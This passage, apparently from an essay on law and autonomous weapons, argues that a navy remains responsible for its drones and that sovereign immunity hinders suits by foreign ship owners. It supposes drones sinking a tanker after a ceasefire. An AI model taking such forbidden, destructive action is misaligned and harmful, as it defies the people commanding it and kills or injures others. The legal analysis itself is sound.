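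The navy couldn't escape responsibility that easily, because lawyers developed those tests for armed groups outside a state's own forces, and a state is already responsible for what its own forces do. Enforcing that responsibility would be harder. If the drones sank a foreign tanker after the ceasefire, its owners would struggle to do what California has done, since states are generally immune from suits in other countries' courts over the actions of their armed forces.
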